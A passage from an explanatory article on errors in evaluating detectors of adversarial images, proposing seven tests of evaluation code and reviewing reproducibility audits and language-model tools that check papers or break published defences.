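| 512 | 0.999 | 2% | 93% | Yes |

With batches of 128, the inflated result still looks plausible. Under these assumptions, a reader would become suspicious only at an AUC above about 0.98. Even then, the reader could not tell from the numbers whether the cause was a leak or a weak attack, and would have to test the code to find out.

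### Automated checking of papers and code

Language models can now apply such checks to many papers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a system that looks for objective errors, such as faulty calculations and contradictions, in papers published at leading machine-learning venues. One model lists possible errors, and a second checks each one to remove false alarms.

AI reviewing systems need evaluating in much the same way as detectors. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into the general claims, mathematics, numbers and citations of 30 preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. They measured how many errors each of twelve reviewing systems found and how often it raised false alarms on the unaltered papers. A system could do well on this benchmark and still miss an error that exists only in the evaluation code.

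Comparing a paper with its code can catch some of those errors. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) is a dataset of mismatches between papers and their code. Some are artificial, and the real ones come from reproducibility studies and user reports on code pages. *Dude* (2026), which proposes dividing the task of finding mismatches among several cooperating models, reports that even the latest language models did poorly on this dataset.

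The Sabre paper called the defence differentiable, but the code treated it as non-differentiable. Batch normalisation in the wrong mode may be harder to find by comparing a paper with its code, because the paper may not mention the mode.

Other tools run the defence itself. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents software that checks classifiers for gradient masking before running computationally intensive attacks, and reports that 92% of the software's warnings were correct. That figure does not show how many cases the software missed, and it comes from a preprint by the tool's developer.

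The most direct test is whether a language model can break a published defence by itself. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave models the code of 24 simplified defences from a self-study course and 51 real implementations from research papers. The table shows the share that they broke:

| System | Course exercises | Real research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
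| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count a defence as broken if the attack reduces its accuracy to below half its clean accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in that version, got 31 of the 51 implementations to process images correctly and obtained gradients for 22, but broke only 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of TensorFlow, a deep-learning library. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the success rates probably understate what current models can do.

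The researchers selected 211 papers with public code but could run the defences from only 46, mostly because of outdated libraries and missing instructions. They stress that this does not mean the other papers contain errors. The models were no better at breaking the defences when given the paper as well as the code, and were sometimes worse.

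## Tests to run on the evaluation code

Anyone with the evaluation code can find most of the errors described so far by running seven tests. The first four check the network and its inputs. The other three repeat the evaluation with a different adversarial group or file format, and their results are hard to interpret if any of the first four has failed. A separate published test checks whether the attack is strong enough.

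The seven tests and their expected results are derived from the earlier sections and are not an established standard. Running the tests requires a stored set of clean images, each paired with its adversarial copy.

### Test 1: the network's mode

Every PyTorch layer has a flag that is true in training mode. The evaluator should check this flag in every layer of the classifier and the detector at every forward pass, because attack code can change the mode partway through. The run should stop if the flag is true in any layer other than a dropout layer that the detector needs in training mode. The evaluator should also look for normalisation layers without running statistics, which use the current batch's statistics in both modes.

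The second half of the test compares the running means, variances and batch counts before and after the evaluation. They should be identical to the last digit. Any difference means at least one forward pass updated them.

The closest documented case of this fault involves a classifier. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) examined a training method from Sarkar and colleagues (2021). The original evaluation code did not freeze the batch-normalisation statistics, which changed the network's behaviour during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze them and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The result combines both changes, so it does not show how much the batch statistics contributed. The fault weakened an attack here rather than leaking labels to a detector,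 but Test 1 would expose it in either case.

Test 1 misses batch dependence that comes from elsewhere, such as the LID detector's comparison of each image with a minibatch. It also misses a custom layer that computes batch statistics in its own code.

### Test 2: the same image in different batches

The evaluator takes a few dozen clean and adversarial images and scores each one four times: alone, in a batch that is all clean or all adversarial, in a mixed batch, and in the same mixed batch in a different order. An image's four scores should differ only by rounding error, which can arise because software can add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. A reasonable tolerance is a thousandth of the standard deviation of the scores across images.

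A noise-based detector needs the same noise for an image each time. The code can ensure this by seeding the noise with the image's number instead of its position in the batch.

Suppose a paper reports an AUC of 0.945 for a detector that scores each image by the average of one channel over its batch. The numbers follow the earlier model, with pure batches of 128 images and an attack that shifts the channel by 0.2 standard deviations. The evaluator picks a clean image whose own channel average is 0.30. If the other images have typical averages, its scores are:

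| How the image is scored | Score |
|---|---|
| Alone | 0.30 |
| With 127 clean images | 0.00 |
| With 63 clean and 64 adversarial images | 0.10 |
| With 127 adversarial images | 0.20 |

A detector that judges single images would have given the same score every time, because the image has not changed. When the evaluator then scores all the images one at a time, the AUC falls from 0.945 to 0.556. The AUC is 0.5 when each batch is exactly half clean and half adversarial.

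Scoring single images in training mode shows that the scores depend on the batch, but the network may not work properly in that mode. With a real network, the next step would be to switch it to evaluation mode and repeat the whole evaluation.

Test 2 detects any effect that the other images in the batch have on an image's result, whatever part of the code causes it. It misses errors that affect an image the same way in every batch, such as wrong scaling or clipping.

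### Test 3: the classifier's input

The evaluator records the data type, minimum and maximum of every batch just before it enters the classifier. Clean and adversarial inputs should have the same data type and stay within the classifier's expected input range.

The next step is to recompute the perturbation from these recorded inputs, with any detector noise switched off. The evaluator converts each value v back to the 0–255 scale,

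p = 255 · (v · std + mean),

and subtracts each clean image from its adversarial copy. In the earlier example, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, a colour value of 200 enters the classifier as 1.422. If the attack raises it to 208, it enters as 1.578, and the conversion recovers the difference of 8. If the code normalised the adversarial image twice, even an unchanged value of 200 would convert back to 363, which no pixel can have.

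For an L∞ budget of 8/255, the largest difference should never exceed 8, and PGD should reach 8 on most images. A largest difference of 1.6 would suggest that the code applied the budget to inputs already divided by 0.2. This check would also have exposed the earlier attack that changed pixels by up to 160 steps. It can also reveal differences in compression or resizing between the groups, because they add to the perturbation.

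The data type matters because 8-bit integers wrap around. Adding 8 to 250 gives 258, which an 8-bit integer stores as 2, so a nearly white pixel becomes nearly black. A range check misses this error because 2 is a valid pixel value, but recomputing the perturbation catches it because the result is 248 instead of 8.

Test 3 works only if the evaluator knows the correct range. It also misses errors that leave the range unchanged, such as swapping the red and blue channels in every image.

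### Test 4: clean accuracy

The evaluator runs the clean test set through the code that computes the detector's scores and compares the classifier's accuracy with the published value for the same weights. If both accuracies were measured on the same images, they should agree to within a few images. On a random sample of images, chance variation may hide small errors.

Moulton, McCully and Hastings (2024), in *Confronting the Reproducibility Crisis*, show why the sample size matters. They tried to reproduce results from VeriGauge, a toolkit for proving that networks are robust, including clean accuracy on MNIST. One network reached 95.00%, against a published 95.05%, but another reached 28.00%, against 35.87%. They treat the larger gaps as a serious failure of reproducibility. However, all five accuracies they measured are whole percentages, which suggests that they tested only 100 images.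 If so, the gap of 7.9 points is 1.6 standard errors and could be due to chance.

Measuring accuracy on clean images can reveal a missing normalisation step, swapped colour channels or the wrong weights. But as the earlier results showed, this accuracy may hardly change when the network is in training mode, and it cannot reveal an error that affects only the adversarial images.

A reproduction can also match the original results without an attack but differ greatly under attack. *Forging Tree-Ring* (2026) describes such a case for Tree-Ring, a method of watermarking AI-generated images. Hwang and colleagues closely matched its original performance on unaltered images, but on rotated images they measured an AUC of 0.463, where the original paper had reported 0.935. They traced the gap to a difference between rotating the image itself and rotating the generator's internal representation of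 it.

### Test 5: the null test

A null test runs clean images through the adversarial branch with a perturbation budget of zero. The attack, conversions, clipping, saving and batching run as usual, but the filter that keeps only successful attacks must be off. Otherwise, the adversarial group would contain only images that the classifier already mislabels.

If both groups contain the same images and the detector adds no noise, each image should get the same score in both. The AUC is then exactly 0.5. Comparing the scores image by image is a more sensitive test than the AUC, because small errors may not change the order of the scores much.

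If the groups contain different images, the AUC varies by chance. For n clean and m adversarial images with independent scores, its standard error when the groups do not differ is

√((n + m + 1)/(12nm)).

With 1,000 images in each group, the standard error is √(2,001/12,000,000), or about 0.013, so a correct evaluation should give an AUC between 0.475 and 0.525 about 95% of the time. An AUC of 0.53 is just outside that range and might be due to chance, so the evaluator should repeat the test with other images. An AUC of 0.60 is almost eight standard errors from 0.5 and almost certainly means that the code treats the groups differently.

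The null test exposes double normalisation, unequal clipping, and differences in resizing or compression. It can also expose running statistics that change during the attack, because PGD still runs the network even when a zero budget leaves the image unchanged. If the attack code returns immediately when the budget is zero, a tiny budget such as 0.001/255 keeps the loop running.

However, the null test can miss the batch-statistics leak. The leak amplifies a small average shift between the groups, and a budget of zero produces no shift. If both groups contain the same images in the same batches, their batch statistics are identical and the AUC is exactly 0.5.

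If the groups contain different images, the leak shows up only as unusually large variation between runs. Suppose the score depends only on the batch, and each group has 1,000 images in batches of 128. Each group then has about eight different scores, so the standard error of the AUC is about 0.15 instead of 0.013. Nearly nine in ten runs would give an AUC outside the range from 0.475 to 0.525, some above and some below. Test 2 finds this error more directly.

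A second null test checks how the evaluation selected its images. The evaluator takes the adversarial examples that the evaluation kept, replaces each with its clean original, and compares these originals with the clean group. If the AUC differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain, the selected images were already unusual before the attack.

### Test 6: random noise in place of the attack

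The evaluator replaces each adversarial perturbation with random noise of the same norm and leaves the rest of the adversarial branch unchanged. One way to generate the noise is to keep the size of the attack's change to each pixel value but choose its sign at random. This preserves every norm mentioned so far, but clipping can then shrink the noise, so the evaluator should measure its norm again after clipping.

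Most noisy images should keep their original label, and the detector should separate them from clean images much less well than it separates adversarial ones. The test has no exact pass mark, because a sound detector may respond slightly to the noise. But if the AUC is 0.95 for both noise and attacks, the detector is probably responding to any alteration, or to a difference in how the code treats clean and altered images. Possible causes include fractional pixel values and changes to the black border of a digit.

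This test can expose a batch-statistics leak that the null test misses. After a ReLU, random noise tends to raise a channel's average, because the ReLU removes changes below zero but keeps those above it. Batches containing only noisy images can therefore have different statistics from batches of clean ones. If the difference is too small, this test will miss the leak too.

Random changes can also reveal a weak attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey of defences, describes a random search that starts far from the original image and moves closer each time it finds an adversarial example.

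### Test 7: one file format for both groups

The evaluator saves the clean and adversarial images as 8-bit PNG files, reloads them all with the same code and scores them again. The AUC should barely change for the adversarial images that still fool the classifier after rounding.

A large drop in detection performance after saving and reloading the images suggests that the detector relied on fractional or out-of-range pixel values, or that the original code prepared the clean and adversarial images differently. Saving the images does not remove traces of earlier compression or resizing. It also does not remove a batch-statistics leak if the code still scores clean and adversarial images in separate batches.

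### Which tests expose which errors

In the table, "yes" means the test should expose the error if the effect is large enough to matter, and "maybe" means whether it does depends on the network or on the order of the code. The last column refers to Zimmermann and colleagues' test of the attack, described below.

| Error | 1 Mode | 2 Batches | 3 Input | 4 Accuracy | 5 Null | 6 Noise | 7 PNG | Attack test |
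|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch statistics used when scoring pure batches | yes | yes | no | maybe | maybe | maybe | no | no |
| Running statistics change between groups | yes | maybe | no | maybe | yes | no | maybe | maybe |
| Adversarial image compared with its own original | no | yes | no | no | no | maybe | no | no |
| All images wrongly scaled | no | no | yes | maybe | no | no | no | no |
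| Only adversarial images wrongly scaled | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | maybe | no |
| Budget in the wrong units | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | maybe |
| Fractional pixel values in one group | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Different compression or resizing | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Noisy copies clipped in one group only | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
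| Unusual images selected for the adversarial group | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Weak or faulty attack | no | no | no | no | no | maybe | no | yes |
| Attack that ignores the detector | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The "yes" for unusual images refers to the second null test, which uses the clean originals.

### Testing the attack with a guaranteed adversarial example

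When an attack fails, either the defence is robust or the attack is too weak. Zimmermann and colleagues devised a test that rules out the first explanation by altering the network so that an adversarial example must exist. For each clean image x, it works as follows:

1. Draw many random images well inside the perturbation budget around x, and one or a few exactly at its edge.
2. Keep all the network's layers except the last, and train a new last layer with two classes. Class 0 contains x and the inner images, and class 1 contains the images at the edge.
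3. Check that the new classifier labels all these images correctly. Each image at the edge is then an adversarial example for x.
4. Run the original attack on the altered network and record whether it finds any adversarial example within the budget.

An attack's test score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. They also try random guessing to find out how hard the test is, because a high score means little if guessing does almost as well.

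When the defence includes a detector, a successful attack must both change the label and avoid detection, so the regular version of the test uses only edge images that the detector accepts. But the detector was not built for the new two-class problem and may rarely reject anything. If so, an attack that ignores the detector could still pass the test.

The inverted version uses edge images that the detector flags, and reverses the detector's output. The attack must now find an image that changes the label and that the detector flags. An adequate attack should pass both versions, because it can optimise either to trigger the detector or to avoid it.

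The original evaluations of 11 of the 13 defences failed, including those of all three detectors. One detector, by Yang and colleagues, had a reported robust accuracy of 99%. The original attack on it targeted only the classifier and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote a new attack that also made the network's internal values resemble those of an ordinary image. This attack scored 0.99 and reduced robust accuracy to below 12%.

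The evaluation by Sarkar and colleagues left the batch statistics unfrozen and scored 0.04. Freezing them and adding PGD steps raised the score to a perfect 1.0.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In Sen and colleagues' evaluation, the attack tried to move each image away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the true label, so it could correct the classifier's existing mistakes. The test could not expose this error because the altered network labels every clean image correctly. For Zhang and Wang's evaluation, the test was too easy because random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time.

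An attack can also fail the test and still break a defence. Nine of the 13 improved attacks passed, and the other four failed even though they greatly reduced the robustness of the defences they targeted. A failed test therefore shows that the attack may miss adversarial examples, but the ones it finds can still be valid.

The evaluator can adjust the test's difficulty, which leaves some freedom to choose a favourable setting. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. The attack passes only if it still does much better than random guessing. In one example, making the test harder reduced the success of two weaker attacks, but a stronger one still succeeded every time.

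This test checks the attack but not the comparison between clean and adversarial scores. An evaluation could pass it and still normalise only one group twice, compress only the clean images, or score all-clean and all-adversarial batches in training mode. The test can detect a budget that is too small if it uses the correct budget to place the edge images. If it uses the same wrong conversion as the attack, it will not detect the error.

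### What authors should release

Running these tests requires the code, the trained network and the data, but many papers do not provide them. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (2023), Olszewski, Lu and colleagues examined 744 machine-learning papers from four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. About 60% provided no code. Of the 298 code releases they tried, 56% did not run after up to an hour of debugging. Only 59 produced results consistent with the paper, or 20% of the releases and 8% of all the papers. Just 17% of the releases included a trained model.

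A smaller, more recent audit, *From Runnable to Verifiable* (Chen, 2026), found public material for only 59 of 104 papers that use language models to confirm software vulnerabilities. Of 18 that Chen tried, ten ran as described, and one more did after changes to the software environment.

Code that runs may still be set up wrongly. *ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) collects 7,553 problems that users reported with the code of 1,149 machine-learning papers. Setup errors that do not cause a crash were the largest category, with 52–59% of the reports at each venue. Every paper included had at least one reported problem, so this does not show how common such errors are overall. GPT-5.5, a language model, read the papers and code without running anything. For about 90% of the papers from one 2026 conference, it found something related to at least one reported problem. It was less successful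 with code that runs but produces wrong numbers, and Li and colleagues conclude that reading the code cannot replace running it.

For a detector of adversarial examples, a release that supports all the tests would contain:

- **Scores:** one row per input, with its score, its group, the number of its source image, the classifier's label, and its batch and position in the batch.
- **Images:** the clean and adversarial images, both as the code scored them and as 8-bit files. For CIFAR-10, 10,000 8-bit images take up about 31 MB before compression.
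- **Code:** everything from loading the images to drawing the ROC curve, with random seeds and exact library versions.
- **Networks:** the weights and running statistics of the classifier, and all fitted parts of the detector.

The tests should use the networks that produced the published results, as Carlini and colleagues recommend in their guidelines on evaluating robustness. They also ask for a one-line script that runs the whole defence on a given input, which would make Test 2 easy to run. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends that authors state a specific claim, including the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows.

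Library versions matter because old code can quickly become hard to run. Moulton and colleagues had to install an outdated version of Python and find a computer with an older graphics card, and could still run only some of the original tests. They recommend containers, which package code with the software it needs, but say these do not replace documentation.

Even if the code no longer runs, a reader can use the table of scores to recompute the AUC and the TPR at a 1% FPR, and to look for a batch leak. If the clean images are in random order and their scores are independent, the standard deviation of the averages of batches of 128 should be only about 9% of that of single scores. If the score depends only on the batch, the two standard deviations are the same. Large variation between batch averages is therefore a warning sign, unless the images were sorted by class or difficulty.

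The scores also record what the authors measured. Some conferences award badges to papers whose code runs, but *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) points out that two common badges show only that the code can produce results, not that it produced the published ones. With the original scores, a reader can compare a new run with the published one image by image. Even a perfect match would not rule out an error in the code, as Olszewski and colleagues note about reproduction in general. For example, rerunning the detector described above with the same pure batches would give an AUC of 0.945 again.
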